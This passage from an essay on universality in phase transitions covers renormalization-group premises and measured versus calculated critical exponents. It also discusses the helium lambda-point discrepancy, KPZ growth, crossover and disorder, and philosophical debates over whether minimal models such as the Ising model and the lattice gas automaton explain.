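3. **Locality.** Distant parts must interact weakly or not at all except through the parts between them, and this must remain true after coarse-graining. Kadanoff assumed it when he let cells interact only with their neighbours. Forces of long enough range lead to other fixed points, as the slowly weakening couplings in the hierarchical model did.
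4. **A fixed point.** The flow has to approach one. Wilson found in 1971 that, once an irrelevant variable is present, the scaling laws follow only if it does.
5. **Few relevant directions.** If most details grew under coarse-graining, systems would drift apart, and matching a toy model to its target would mean adjusting nearly everything. Two dimensions come close to this at the Gaussian fixed point, where every power of M has exponent 2. Mandal connects this with the unusually rich variety of universality classes there.

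For real materials, physicists have established some of these premises better than others, and Franklin thinks textbook accounts obscure the gaps. He argues that block-spin calculations start from a magnet and show which of its details are irrelevant, but do not show that a fluid flows to the same fixed point. The lattice gas partly answers this objection, but it relies on a mapping that does not come from renormalization, and it replaces the fluid with a crude substitute before the calculation begins. Franklin's objection seems right about the chain and square lattice examples, which do not involve a fluid.

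Franklin thinks Wilson's version does better because it starts from symmetry. It covers any three-dimensional system whose order parameter is a single number at each point and whose energy doesn't change when that number changes sign. It also classifies in advance the terms that could distinguish one such system from another. The M⁶ term, which is on the border between relevant and irrelevant in three dimensions, is irrelevant in low-order calculations. But Franklin concedes that nobody knows how to write down the specific irrelevant terms that distinguish one real fluid from another. The case for putting xenon in the same class as the Ising model therefore rests on a general argument from symmetry and on the measured exponents.

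## How well is universality confirmed, and what does it leave undetermined?

Physicists know the exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model to six or more digits, and most measurements on fluids and magnets agree with them to within a few percent. Nobody has proved that all members of a universality class must share the same exponents, so the evidence for universality is the agreement among many different systems and methods. However, the most precise measurement of a critical exponent, made on liquid helium in orbit, differs slightly from the best calculations. Universality does not determine most properties of a material, and it does not apply to some phase transitions.

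### What puts two systems in the same class

*Idealizations and Analogies* (Rodriguez, 2021) explains that the universality class of a system with short-range forces depends essentially on two features, the number d of spatial dimensions and the number n of components of the order parameter. For a liquid and its gas, the order parameter is the difference in density. For a uniaxial magnet, whose spins favour one axis, it is the magnetization, and for a binary alloy it is a measure of how regularly the two kinds of atom alternate. Each of these is a single number, so all three systems have n = 1. They also have d = 3, which puts them in the Ising class.

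Superfluid helium has an order parameter with a size and a phase, so n = 2 and it belongs to the XY class. A magnet whose spins can point in any direction has n = 3 and belongs to the Heisenberg class. The correlation-length exponent ν is about 0.630, 0.672 and 0.712 for n = 1, 2 and 3, so telling these classes apart requires a precise measurement.

Counting the order parameter's components is shorthand for identifying its symmetry, but order parameters with the same number of components can have different symmetries. In the q-state clock model, each spin is an arrow that can point in q evenly spaced directions, and the order parameter has two components for any q above 2. When q is 4, the components of each arrow can be written as (σ + τ)/2 and (σ − τ)/2, where σ and τ are up-or-down spins. The dot product of two neighbouring arrows is then ½(σσ′ + ττ′), which describes two independent Ising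 models, so the four-state clock model has Ising exponents.

*Eliminating leading and subleading corrections to scaling* (Hasenbusch, 2025) reviews simulations in which the clock model has XY exponents when its spins can point in five or six directions. Near the critical point, its large-scale magnetization behaves as though the spins could point in any direction. Near the XY fixed point, a weak preference for q directions changes under renormalization with an exponent of 0.89 for q = 3, −0.11 for q = 4 and about −1.2 for q = 5. The preference grows if the exponent is positive and shrinks if it is negative, so a weak preference for four directions is irrelevant too. But irrelevance guarantees only that small differences die out, and the four-state clock model starts too far from the XY fixed point to reach it.

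"Short-range" also has a definite meaning. In 1972 Michael Fisher, Shang-keng Ma and Bernie Nickel studied couplings that fall off as a power of the distance r. In three dimensions, couplings that fall off more slowly than 1/r^4.5 give mean-field exponents, and those that fall off faster than about 1/r^5 give the ordinary short-range exponents. In between, the exponents change continuously with the power. Xenon atoms attract one another with an energy proportional to 1/r^6, so their interaction counts as short-range. Freeman Dyson proved in 1969 that even Ising's chain has a phase transition to a magnetized state when its coupling falls off as 1/r^a, with a between 1 and 2.

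Magnetic atoms also interact like small bar magnets, with an energy that falls off as 1/r³ and depends on direction. Very close to the critical point of a uniaxial ferromagnet, this interaction dominates and produces mean-field exponents with logarithmic corrections. It largely cancels in an antiferromagnet, where neighbouring spins point in opposite directions and the order parameter is the difference in magnetization between the two interleaved sets of spins. Uniaxial antiferromagnets are therefore the cleanest magnetic tests of the Ising class.

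The dimension that determines a system's universality class can differ from its spatial dimension. *Quantum critical properties of Bose-Hubbard models* (2019) concerns atoms that hop between the sites of a two-dimensional lattice at absolute zero. At special settings this system belongs to the same three-dimensional class as helium, because quantum fluctuations in time act as an extra dimension. In calculations, the dimension d can also take non-integer values. Bonanno, Cappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Ising Universality Class in 3 ≤ d < 4 dimensions*, computed Ising exponents throughout that range to about one part in a thousand and found very good agreement between methods.

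### The Ising exponents in three dimensions

The most precise values of the critical exponents come from the conformal bootstrap. Physicists assume that a system at its critical point looks the same after any transformation that preserves angles, even if the magnification varies from place to place. This symmetry strongly restricts how fluctuations at four different points can be correlated. Physicists can calculate such a correlation by pairing the points in different ways, and every pairing must give the same answer. A computer search rules out most candidate exponents because they fail this test, leaving a small region of allowed values.

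The calculation involves no lattice, coupling or temperature. For the Ising class, its main inputs are the dimension, the up-down symmetry and the assumption that only temperature and field are relevant. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) added correlations of the stress tensor, which describes the flow of energy and momentum, and made the allowed region about fifty times smaller.

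The table compares their values with those from Monte Carlo simulation, which samples spin configurations with probability proportional to their Boltzmann weights. Digits in parentheses give the uncertainty in the last digits, so 0.64(1) means 0.64 ± 0.01.

| Exponent | Bootstrap | Monte Carlo | Fluids | Iron fluoride | Two dimensions (exact) | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν (correlation length) | 0.62997097(12) | 0.62998(5) | – | 0.64(1) | 1 | 1/2 |
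| η (decay of correlations at T_c) | 0.036297612(48) | 0.036284(40) | – | – | 1/4 | 0 |
| β (order parameter) | 0.3264187(1) | 0.32642(3) | 0.345(15), xenon | 0.325(5) | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| γ (susceptibility) | 1.2370755(3) | 1.2371(1) | – | 1.25(2) | 7/4 | 1 |
| α (specific heat) | 0.1100871(4) | 0.1101(2) | 0.11(3), sulphur hexafluoride | – | 0 (logarithm) | 0 (jump) |

The theoretical calculations give ν and η directly. The other three exponents follow from the scaling relations β = ν(1 + η)/2, γ = ν(2 − η) and α = 2 − 3ν. For iron fluoride, a uniaxial antiferromagnet, Gunther Wertheim and D. N. E. Buchanan obtained β from gamma-ray absorption in 1967, and David Belanger and Hideki Yoshizawa measured ν and γ by neutron scattering in 1987. The specific-heat data for sulphur hexafluoride come from a Spacelab flight, which A. Haupt and J. Straub analysed in 1999.

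Every measured value in the table lies within about 1.3 standard errors of the calculated one. The two-dimensional and mean-field values are far outside the error bars, though the specific heat alone would be a weak test. The table also explains the gap between the lattice gas and xenon that worried Fisher. The modern value of 0.326 lies between the old lattice-gas estimates, which were at most 0.318, and the measured 0.345. So the gap arose because the early extrapolations were too low and the measurement was probably a little high, not because the model was wrong.

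Other methods agree less precisely. *Seven- and eight-loop critical exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model* (Shapoval, Honchar and colleagues, 2026) collects dozens of estimates, including ν = 0.63012(16) from high-temperature series. It also takes Wilson and Fisher's expansion in ε = 4 − d to its highest available orders. The terms of this series eventually grow without limit, so physicists have to resum it with special techniques instead of adding the terms up. The results are accurate, but they disagree slightly and systematically with the bootstrap, and extra terms do not remove the disagreement. The renormalization group explains why different systems share exponents, but the ε expansion is no longer the best way to calculate them.

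A more direct test is to change the microscopic model and see whether the exponents move. Qian, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Ising models on the hydrogen peroxide and other lattices*, simulated six models with up to 256³ spins. One of them uses spins that can also be zero, as if some sites were empty. Converted to critical temperatures and values of ν, their separate fits give:

| Model | Neighbours per spin | kT_c/J | ν |
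|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen peroxide lattice | 3 | 1.743 | 0.63022(12) |
| Diamond lattice | 4 | 2.705 | 0.63016(8) |
| Simple cubic lattice | 6 | 4.512 | 0.63008(9) |
| Simple cubic, some sites empty | 6 | 2.542 | 0.63021(11) |
| Simple cubic, longer reach | 26 | 23.24 | 0.63007(10) |
| Simple cubic, longest reach | 32 | 29.13 | 0.63004(8) |

The critical temperatures differ by a factor of 17 and the exponents by 0.03%. Qian and colleagues then fitted all six models together, assuming exact universality, and got y_t = 1/ν = 1.58693(9), about five of their standard errors below the bootstrap value of 1.58737. They suggest that the cause is either a limitation of the simulation method or error bars that are too small. The second seems likely, since such fits depend on how many correction terms one includes.

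Universality still lacks a rigorous basis. Mathematicians have proved that the three-dimensional Ising model has a continuous transition. But according to *Critical Ising Model on the Periodic Cubic Lattice (Z/LZ)³* (2026), nobody has yet rigorously constructed its large-scale limit at the critical point, and the conformal symmetry that the bootstrap assumes remains a conjecture. The close agreement between the bootstrap and lattice simulations is strong evidence for this conjecture.

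### Helium on the space shuttle

Helium becomes a superfluid at about 2.18 K, where its specific heat has a sharp peak. This is called the lambda transition, after the peak's shape. The transition suits precise tests better than the critical point of a gas does, because gravity disturbs it less. In any fluid, gravity compresses the bottom of a sample more than the top. In a sample of xenon 1 mm high, this distorts the singularity once the temperature is within about one part in 10,000 of T_c. In helium the same effect blurs the transition by only 1.3 millionths of a kelvin per centimetre of height, and experimenters on the ground can get within about one part in 10 million of the transition temperature.

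To get closer still to the transition, John Lipa's group at Stanford flew liquid helium in a sealed copper sphere on the space shuttle Columbia in October 1992. They warmed the helium with small pulses of heat and measured how much its temperature rose, reaching within two billionths of a kelvin of the transition. Their first analysis gave a specific-heat exponent α of about −0.0106. *Theory and Satellite Experiment for Critical Exponent alpha of lambda-Transition* reports a calculated value of −0.0113 ± 0.0010, which agrees with the measured one within the uncertainty.

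The agreement did not last. In 2003 Lipa, Nissen and colleagues published a more careful analysis, *Specific Heat of Liquid Helium in Zero Gravity*, which gave α = −0.0127 ± 0.0003. The revision moved the result by more than five times the uncertainty they had originally quoted. It corresponds to ν = 0.6709(1), while theorists came to agree on a slightly larger number:

- Simulations combined with high-temperature series gave 0.6717(1).
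- Simulation alone later gave 0.67169(7).
- The conformal bootstrap gave 0.671754(99), with a rigorous error bar, in *Carving out OPE space and precise O(2) model critical exponents*, by Chester, Landry and colleagues (2019).
- Hasenbusch obtained 1/ν = 1.48872(5) in his 2025 simulations, or ν = 0.67172(2).

The difference in ν is only about 0.1%, but that is eight times the experimental uncertainty. Rychkov (2020), in *Conformal bootstrap and the λ-point specific heat experimental anomaly*, noted that renormalization group calculations could not settle the matter. *New Developments in the Numerical Conformal Bootstrap* (2023) describes the controversy as resolved, but this can only mean that theorists now agree with one another. Hasenbusch has little doubt about the theoretical value and would like someone to reanalyse the data or repeat the experiment.

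The error probably lies in the experiment or its analysis, because the bootstrap and the simulations agree even though they use almost entirely different methods. To extract α, Lipa and colleagues had to fit a formula with several correction terms whose sizes they did not know in advance. But they estimated that leaving out the next term would shift α by about 0.00008, which is far less than the discrepancy of about 0.0025. Nobody has identified a mistake large enough to explain the discrepancy.

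Another possibility is that helium does not belong to the XY class, but this is hard to believe because the XY symmetry is exact in helium. Chester and colleagues point out that rotating the phase of the superfluid's wavefunction changes nothing physical, so no stray influence can favour one phase over another.

### Growth in a liquid crystal

Universality also occurs in systems that never settle into equilibrium. In 1986 Mehran Kardar, Giorgio Parisi and Yi-Cheng Zhang proposed an equation for the height h of a growing edge at position x and time t:

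∂h/∂t = a ∂²h/∂x² + b (∂h/∂x)² + noise

The first term smooths out bumps. The second arises because an edge grows at right angles to itself, so a sloping part gains height faster than a level one. The noise keeps the edge rough. In the long run, the height of the bumps grows as t^(1/3) and their width as t^(2/3), for any non-zero a and b and whatever the strength of the noise. This behaviour does not require tuning a temperature. Systems that share it form the KPZ class.

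Kazumasa Takeuchi and Masaki Sano tested the prediction at the University of Tokyo and published their results from 2010 to 2012. They put a thin layer of liquid crystal, a fluid of rod-shaped molecules, between glass plates and applied a voltage that made it turbulent. A laser pulse then started a second, more disordered kind of turbulence, which spread through the first. They filmed its advancing edge in about a thousand runs that started from a point and about a thousand that started from a line. The measured exponents agreed with the predicted 1/3 and 2/3 to within a few percent.

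They could also compare the full distribution of the fluctuations. Theory gives the height at a point as

h ≈ vt + (Γt)^(1/3) χ

where χ is a random number. The speed v and the constant Γ depend on the material and the voltage, but the distribution of χ should not. Mathematicians had worked it out exactly for a few toy models of growth, such as particles hopping along a line. It is the distribution of the largest eigenvalue of a large random matrix, and it is lopsided, unlike a Gaussian. The liquid crystal matched it closely.

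This is better evidence than a pair of exponents, since a false theory could more easily match two numbers than a whole curve. The experiment also confirmed that circular patches and flat fronts share both exponents but differ in the distribution of χ, which has a skewness of about 0.22 for the patches and 0.29 for the fronts. So the KPZ class has subclasses that depend on the overall shape of the edge, which is not a microscopic detail.

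### What the class leaves open

Belonging to a class fixes the exponents, the scaling functions and certain ratios. It does not fix the critical temperature. The two-dimensional Ising model has an exact critical temperature on each of three common lattices:

| Lattice | Neighbours | Condition at T_c, with K = J/kT_c | kT_c/J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | sinh 2K = 1 | 2.269 |
| Triangular | 6 | e^(4K) = 3 | 3.641 |
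| Honeycomb | 3 | cosh 2K = 2 | 1.519 |

All three have the critical exponents β = 1/8 and ν = 1. An engineer cannot predict when a magnet will fail from its universality class, because that depends on details that renormalization discards. The same is true of fluids. Rodriguez gives the critical temperature of xenon as 17 °C and of neon as −229 °C, though both are in the Ising class.

The size of a singular quantity is non-universal too. In helium, the height of the specific-heat peak varies with pressure, but in theory the ratio of the singularity's strengths just above and just below the transition should not. Lipa and colleagues measured this ratio as 1.053 ± 0.002, in good agreement with a theoretical estimate. Away from the critical point, even the exponents no longer apply, and fluids and magnets in the same class behave quite differently, as Franklin emphasizes.

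### How close is close enough

The simple power laws are exact only in the limit of the critical point. At a fractional distance t below the critical temperature, the order parameter follows

M = B t^β (1 + a t^Δ + …)

where Δ is about 0.52 in the Ising class. The exponents β and Δ are universal, but B and a differ from one material to another. The correction comes from the leading irrelevant coupling, which has not yet shrunk to nothing. If a is ½, an experimenter who fits a plain power law to data around t = 0.01 will find an exponent of 0.349, not 0.326. Around t = 0.0001 the answer would be 0.329, but in a gas on Earth gravity begins to distort the data there. This may be why xenon's measured exponent came out high. Lipa and colleagues think gas measurements give the theory only weak support for this reason.

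Simulations have the same problem, with the size of the simulated lattice in place of t. In the six models of Qian and colleagues, the leading correction is positive for the lattices with few neighbours, negative for those with 26 or 32, and almost zero for the model with empty sites. Because the correction depends on the model, Hasenbusch can adjust his clock model until the leading correction disappears. The adjusted model gives helium's exponents more accurately, even though it resembles helium no more closely than before.

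A system can also show the exponents of one class and then those of another as it nears the critical point, a change called crossover. For example, a magnet's spins might lie in a plane and slightly prefer one line within it, with a preference 0.1% as strong as the main coupling. This preference is relevant at the XY fixed point, with an exponent of 1.76. It becomes comparable to the main coupling when the correlation length is about 50 lattice spacings, since 50^1.76 is roughly 1,000. With ν = 0.672, that corresponds to t of about 0.003. By this rough estimate, an experiment would measure approximate XY exponents at t = 0.05 and Ising exponents at t = 0.0001.

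Some crossovers are too slow or too late to observe. *Conformal field theory for particle physicists* (2022) reports that the bootstrap has rigorously shown the Heisenberg class to be unstable, so full rotational symmetry tends to break down, which a crystal's cubic structure can cause. But the disturbance grows with an exponent of only about 0.01, so the length scale must increase by a factor of about 10³⁰ for the disturbance to double. Cubic magnets can therefore keep exponents very close to the Heisenberg values at any temperature an experimenter can reach.

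Conventional superconductors show a similar effect. Their electrons pair up over such long distances that each pair overlaps a huge number of others, so averaging over neighbours works extremely well. Mean-field exponents hold until t is far too small to measure. The theory strictly assigns these materials to another universality class, but that class's exponents have no practical use for them.

### Transitions that do not fit

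Universality does not apply to first-order transitions, such as water boiling at ordinary pressure. The correlation length stays finite at these transitions, so renormalization eventually reaches a scale where the system looks trivial, and different materials need not behave alike. Dimension, symmetry and range of forces define a universality class, but they do not determine whether a system's transition is continuous or first-order. Hasenbusch gives the example of a clock model in which some sites can have no arrow. As empty sites become more favourable, the transition changes from continuous to first-order, although all three features stay the same. Inferring XY exponents from these features would therefore be wrong over part of the model's range.

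Impurities can change a magnet's universality class. Suppose the strength of the bonds varies at random from place to place. A region as wide as the correlation length ξ contains about ξ^d bonds, so its local critical temperature differs from the average by an amount proportional to ξ^(−d/2). As the magnet approaches its critical point, ξ grows and the distance from that point shrinks as ξ^(−1/ν). In 1974 Brooks Harris argued that the disorder does not change the class if the local differences shrink faster than this distance, which requires dν > 2. Since α = 2 − dν, this condition is equivalent to α < 0.

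Helium narrowly satisfies the Harris criterion, so weak disorder should not change its exponents. The three-dimensional Ising class does not satisfy it, because its α is positive (0.11), and even weak disorder should eventually lead to new exponents. Simulations of disordered Ising models give ν of about 0.683. In iron fluoride with about half the iron replaced by nonmagnetic zinc, experimenters measured ν = 0.69(1), compared with 0.64(1) for the pure crystal. The theory of universality accounts for this change, but a toy model without impurities gives the wrong exponents for the disordered crystal.

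In 1971 Rodney Baxter solved a stranger case, the two-dimensional eight-vertex model. It is equivalent to two interleaved Ising lattices with an extra coupling that involves two spins from each. The exponents change continuously with the strength of this coupling, and β equals 1/8 only when the coupling is zero. Dimension, symmetry and range stay the same throughout, so these three features do not fix the exponents.

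Kadanoff and Franz Wegner explained Baxter's result in the same year. A coupling between the energies of two lattices has the exponent 2y_t − d. In two dimensions y_t is 1, so the exponent is zero and the coupling is marginal. It stays constant under renormalization, which gives a line of fixed points with different exponents. In three dimensions 2y_t − d is about 0.17, so the coupling grows and no such line appears. Baxter's model was a serious problem for universality when he solved it, but renormalization shows that its varying exponents depend on an unusual coincidence.

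Irrelevant couplings can also affect critical behaviour. In Landau's theory M² = a(T_c − T)/2b, where b is the coefficient of M⁴. Above four dimensions b is irrelevant and shrinks towards zero under renormalization, but we cannot set it to zero because the formula for M² divides by it. Physicists call such a coupling dangerously irrelevant. In five dimensions y_t is 2 and y_h is 3.5 at the Gaussian fixed point, so Kadanoff's formula β = (d − y_h)/y_t gives 3/4. Getting the correct value, 1/2, requires keeping track of b.

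The clock model has a similar coupling, which favors q directions. When q is 5 or more, this preference dies away at the critical point, and the exponents are those of the XY class. Below the critical temperature, the preference returns at large scales, and the magnetization of a large sample settles on one of the q allowed directions. A model with no preferred directions would have the right exponents but the wrong low-temperature state.

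## Why does a minimal model explain anything, and is universality the only reason to trust one?

The Ising model reproduces xenon's critical exponents and gets almost everything else about xenon wrong, including its critical temperature. Philosophers disagree about whether it explains those exponents or merely matches them. On the usual view, a model explains by accurately representing the features of its target that matter, such as the causes, and simplifying the rest is harmless. The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice think this view fails for minimal models, toy models that keep only what they need to reproduce a behaviour common to a class of systems.

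Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that a minimal model explains the behavior of real systems because a separate argument shows that the details distinguishing it from them are irrelevant, not because it resembles them. For the Ising model and xenon, that argument is renormalization. The two philosophers take the idea of a minimal model from the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld, who described it as the model that "most economically caricatures the essential physics."

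### A fluid on a grid

Their main example is a fluid. Water, oil and air all obey the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid's velocity and pressure vary in space and time. The molecules affect these equations only through a few numbers, such as density and viscosity.

In the 1980s physicists built a very crude model of a fluid, the lattice gas automaton. Identical particles move on a flat grid in which every site has six neighbours. At each time step, every particle moves one site along its direction of travel. When two particles meet head on, they leave along a line rotated 60 degrees from the one they arrived on. Collisions conserve the number of particles and their total momentum. Averaging over large blocks of sites gives a density and a velocity for each block, as in a real fluid. In 1989 Leo Kadanoff, Guy McNamara and Gianluigi Zanetti compared simulations of the automaton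 with theory and found the parabolic profile of smooth flow in a pipe, fastest in the middle and zero at the walls.

Real molecules do not move in step along six directions. Batterman and Rice explain the automaton's success by imagining a space of possible systems that contains both it and real fluids, together with a coarse-graining transformation that removes small-scale detail. In their account the automaton and the fluids flow to the same fixed point, and the features they have in common are locality, conservation and symmetry. Batterman and Rice say the calculation answers three questions that a list of common features leaves open:

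- Why does the behaviour require these features?
- Why do the other details make no difference?
- Why do such different systems have the features in common?

An earlier automaton that lacked this symmetry provides an easy check on the requirement. It ran on a square grid and also conserved particles and momentum, but its large-scale behavior depended on the flow's direction relative to the grid. Six directions are enough to remove this effect in two dimensions. Even then the match is imperfect, because the term for how the fluid carries its own momentum is multiplied by a factor that depends on density, and users have to remove this factor by rescaling.

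The renormalization story is only a sketch for this example. Physicists usually derive the automaton's fluid equations by a different method, expanding in the ratio of the grid spacing to the size of the flow. Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, argues that the renormalization group cannot by itself answer the three questions. He seems right about the last one. Water conserves momentum because of the laws governing its molecules, while the automaton does so because its designers chose collision rules that conserve it. Coarse-graining shows why momentum conservation matters at large scales, but not why both systems have it.

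### Sons and daughters

Batterman and Rice's other example comes from biology. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher (a different Fisher from the one who compared xenon with the lattice gas) explained why so many species produce about equal numbers of males and females. Every child has one father and one mother, so the sons of a generation have as many children in total as the daughters. Suppose that a fraction p of the young are male. The average son then has (1 − p)/p times as many children as the average daughter. A parent with a fraction s of sons can therefore expect grandchildren in proportion to

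(1 − s) + s(1 − p)/p

If p is 0.4, a son gives his parents on average 1.5 times as many grandchildren as a daughter does, so parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren. If p is 0.6, a son gives them only two thirds as many as a daughter. Selection therefore pushes p towards 1/2, where the choice of s makes no difference. In some species a few males father most of the young and many father none, but this doesn't change the result, because the argument depends only on the average number of offspring per male. If a son takes more resources to raise than a daughter, the same argument predicts that parents will devote equal total resources to each sex and so produce fewer sons.

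The argument assumes that parents can exchange sons for daughters at a fixed rate and that offspring mate across the whole population. In 1967 William Hamilton studied species that break the second assumption, such as small wasps that mate where they hatch, so that brothers compete with one another for mates. If n mothers lay their eggs in one place, selection favours broods in which a fraction (n − 1)/2n are sons, which is a quarter when n is 2.

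Fisher's argument involves no scale, coarse-graining or fixed point. The details of the species are irrelevant because they never enter the formula for the number of grandchildren. So details can be shown to be irrelevant without renormalization, which helps Batterman and Rice's general claim. But the lack of renormalization also makes "universality class" a loose term for populations of animals. Rodriguez points out that Batterman moves between the physicists' technical sense of universality, which involves shared exponents and scale invariance, and the older sense of a rule that covers many cases.

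### Lange's objections

The philosopher Marc Lange published three objections to Batterman and Rice's account of minimal models in 2015. McKenna's *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* sets out the objections and defends the account against them.

Lange first objects that if the automaton explains the flow of water because both belong to the same class, then water should equally explain the automaton. Yet scientists never explain a simplified model by the behaviour of a complicated real system. McKenna replies that Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern that many systems follow. On this reading, the explanation is the calculation that determines which systems belong to the class, and neither the automaton nor the water explains the other.

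Batterman had already distinguished why a particular strut buckled under a load from why struts in general buckle at a critical load. Rodriguez draws a similar distinction for critical points. One can deduce that xenon has the Ising exponents from the rule that every three-dimensional system with a one-component order parameter has them. But this deduction assumes universality, and renormalization matters because it explains why the rule holds.

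McKenna answers the objection but accepts that the model explains nothing by itself, contrary to what the phrase "minimal model explanation" seems to suggest. The calculation explains why many systems behave alike, and so why physicists can use the model to study them.

Lange also argued that the account collapses into the view it opposes. If all members of a class flow to one fixed point, then flowing there is a feature they have in common, and that feature seems to explain their shared behaviour. McKenna answers that Batterman and Rice never deny that the systems have features in common. On McKenna's reading, they reject accounts that use the same facts to say both what a model must get right and why it explains. This defence is rather thin, and Lange seems mostly right that theirs is a common-features account. But nobody can discover this common feature just by comparing a grid of up-or-down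 spins with a flask of xenon. Someone has to show that both flow to the same fixed point, which takes more than noticing that a toy model looks like its target.

Finally, Lange asks why an explanation has to answer Batterman and Rice's three further questions, since a symmetry can explain how a fluid behaves even if nobody knows why the symmetry holds. McKenna replies that without the answers, the match between automaton and fluid might be a coincidence, and engineers would not know how far to rely on it. McKenna allows that people could still use the automaton to predict and investigate. Physicists were in this position with the lattice gas in 1964, when they had no principled way to tell which of its untested properties to believe.

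### What kind of explanation is it?

Philosophers who accept that renormalization explains universality still disagree about how. Franklin compares universality to a custom that a traveller notices abroad, where the youngest child in every house sleeps with their head lower than their feet. One family says this makes the child taller, another that it makes the child cleverer, and a third that it keeps the child's head cool. Each answer might be true, but it would still be a coincidence that every family does the same thing. Similarly, deriving the exponents separately for each material would not explain why they agree.

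Franklin thinks that block-spin methods (real-space renormalization) provide at most a separate derivation for each system, whereas Wilson's field-theoretic renormalization covers every system with the same symmetry and dimension.

Franklin argues that this version's success depends on more than physicists' choice of a one-component order parameter for both a magnet and a fluid. Someone still has to show that the terms this shared description leaves out make no difference near the critical point, and the renormalization group does this.

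Franklin also answers critics who worry that nobody can write down the irrelevant terms for a real fluid. When a magnet whose spins slightly prefer one axis crosses over to Ising exponents, physicists can identify the term in the theory that represents this preference, so at least some terms represent physical details. This support is indirect, because the terms in the crossover case are relevant, and Franklin has to assume that irrelevant terms correspond to details in the same way.

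Saatsi and Reutlinger (2018), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, look for the explanation in what would have happened otherwise. On their account, an explanation must allow one to infer the fact in question, and must also show how that fact would change if the conditions were different. Renormalization does both. For a three-dimensional Ising magnet, whose order-parameter exponent β is 0.326, it supports statements such as these:

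| If the magnet had had | its β would have been |
|---|---|
| two dimensions instead of three | 1/8 |
| an order parameter with two components and full rotational symmetry | about 0.349 |
| couplings that fall off more slowly than 1/r^4.5 | 1/2 |

This seems the most useful of the philosophical accounts for justifying a toy model, because it concerns the changes that would break the match. But a full account has to include more than dimension, symmetry and range. Adding impurities to an Ising magnet changes its exponents, and making empty sites more favourable can turn a continuous transition into a first-order one.

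Saatsi and Reutlinger consider the explanation non-causal. Given the laws of statistical physics and the transformation, it follows mathematically that two systems belong to the same class, just as it follows that two pairs of forces have the same sum. But there is a reasonable case that the explanation is causal. Many philosophers treat something as a cause if intervening on it would change the effect, and experimenters can intervene on several of the conditions that fix the class. For example, they can replace some of the iron in iron fluoride with zinc, or grow a magnetic film only a few atoms thick. The forces between the spins also produce the ordering.

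Both sides are partly right, because an experimenter's changes to the crystal are a cause of the new exponents, while the convergence of many different systems on one fixed point is a mathematical fact. Whether the explanation is called causal or mathematical matters little for toy models, because either way someone has to show that the omitted details make no difference.

### Whether the infinities matter

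Renormalization explains critical behavior using a fixed point with an infinite correlation length, but a real magnet contains a finite number of atoms. Batterman and the philosopher Margaret Morrison conclude that infinite systems are essential to the explanation. If they are right, the explanation depends on the false assumption that the magnet is infinite. Morrison also takes the need for infinite systems as evidence against reductionism, the view that the theory of a material's atoms accounts for everything the material does.

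Wu (2021), in *Explaining Universality*, starts from two shapes used by the philosopher John Norton. Stretch a sphere of radius 1 into a longer and longer capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. Its surface area divided by its volume starts at 3 and approaches 2, the value for an infinitely long cylinder. Now stretch the sphere into a longer and longer ellipsoid of the same width. The shape again approaches an infinite cylinder, but the ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, instead of 2. So we can sometimes, but not always, infer the properties of very large finite systems from those of an infinite one.

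Norton would reject the infinite system whenever the two values disagree. Wu thinks this is too hasty, because the property may be irrelevant to the explanation, or a different property of finite systems could serve equally well in place of the infinite system. Infinite systems are indispensable only if neither is true.

The use of renormalization is disputed because only an infinite system at its critical point flows all the way to the fixed point. A finite system approaches it and then moves away. Wu argues that getting close is enough, because the exponents come from a linear approximation that holds in a region around the fixed point, and a large finite system can enter this region. Wu proves that, under certain conditions, grouping systems by whether they enter this region gives the same universality classes as grouping them by where they would flow if they were infinite.

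Even a finite magnet can plausibly lose nearly all trace of its microscopic details under renormalization. Suppose an Ising magnet has a correlation length of 1,000 sites and each round of renormalization halves the resolution. The correlation length shrinks to a single site after about ten rounds. In three dimensions, the most persistent irrelevant deviation shrinks as the length scale to the power −0.83, so by then it is about 0.3% of its original size.

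Saatsi and Reutlinger reach a similar view even while granting, for the sake of argument, that physicists cannot do without fixed points. They treat fixed points as tools for learning about large finite systems, much as a map's grid lines are useful without being features of the land. This seems right, and it means that the infinite limit is no reason to distrust the argument, as long as someone can estimate how near a real system comes to it.

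### Flocks and swarms

Rice later applied the idea to active matter, meaning systems of self-propelled units such as bacteria, migrating cells and birds. Ecologists and physicists use the same few simple models for systems whose mechanisms have little in common. Birds watch one another, for example, while bacteria collide and stir the liquid around them. Rice argues that this practice is justified because the models belong to the same universality classes as the real systems, and that a search for a common cause cannot justify it.

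The best-known model of this kind is Tamás Vicsek's, from 1995. Each particle moves at a constant speed. At every step it adopts the average direction of the particles within a fixed distance, plus a random error. If the error is small, all the particles end up moving roughly the same way. Vicsek and his colleagues reported that the transition to this aligned motion is continuous and has its own critical exponents. Larger simulations in 2004 found dense bands of aligned particles sweeping through a sparse, disordered background, and a transition with a jump, which has no critical exponents for other systems to share.

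A renormalization theory of the moving flock, away from the transition, still predicts how fluctuations grow with scale. So Rice's argument may work for some properties of flocks, but only if real flocks belong to the same universality class as the model, and the evidence for that is much weaker than it is for fluids and magnets. A universality argument has to show more than that two systems with different mechanisms look alike.

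### Oscillators, atoms and electrons

Physicists also rely on many simple models that have nothing to do with universality classes. One is the ideal gas, whose molecules take up no space and exert no forces on one another except when they collide. According to Rodriguez, this model applies to many gases because they are physically analogous, in that the molecules of any dilute gas are far apart. The ideal gas law is about 0.5% off for carbon dioxide at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, and about 30% off at 50 atmospheres. Physicists can estimate the error at any pressure from measurements of how the molecules interact, so they know when to stop using the model.

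The harmonic oscillator, a mass on an ideal spring, rests on what Rodriguez calls a formal analogy. The same equation describes a spring, a pendulum and the current in certain electrical circuits, which have no physical parts in common. For mechanical systems, there is a simple reason why it turns up so often. Near a point where a smooth energy curve has its minimum, the energy is usually

E ≈ E₀ + ½kx²

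where x is the distance from the minimum and k measures how sharply the curve bends. The higher powers of x shrink faster than x² as x gets smaller. This resembles the argument that most couplings are irrelevant, though it needs no averaging over fine detail. It also gives a measure of the error. A real pendulum that swings 10 degrees to either side takes 0.2% longer than the formula predicts, and one that swings 90 degrees takes 18% longer.

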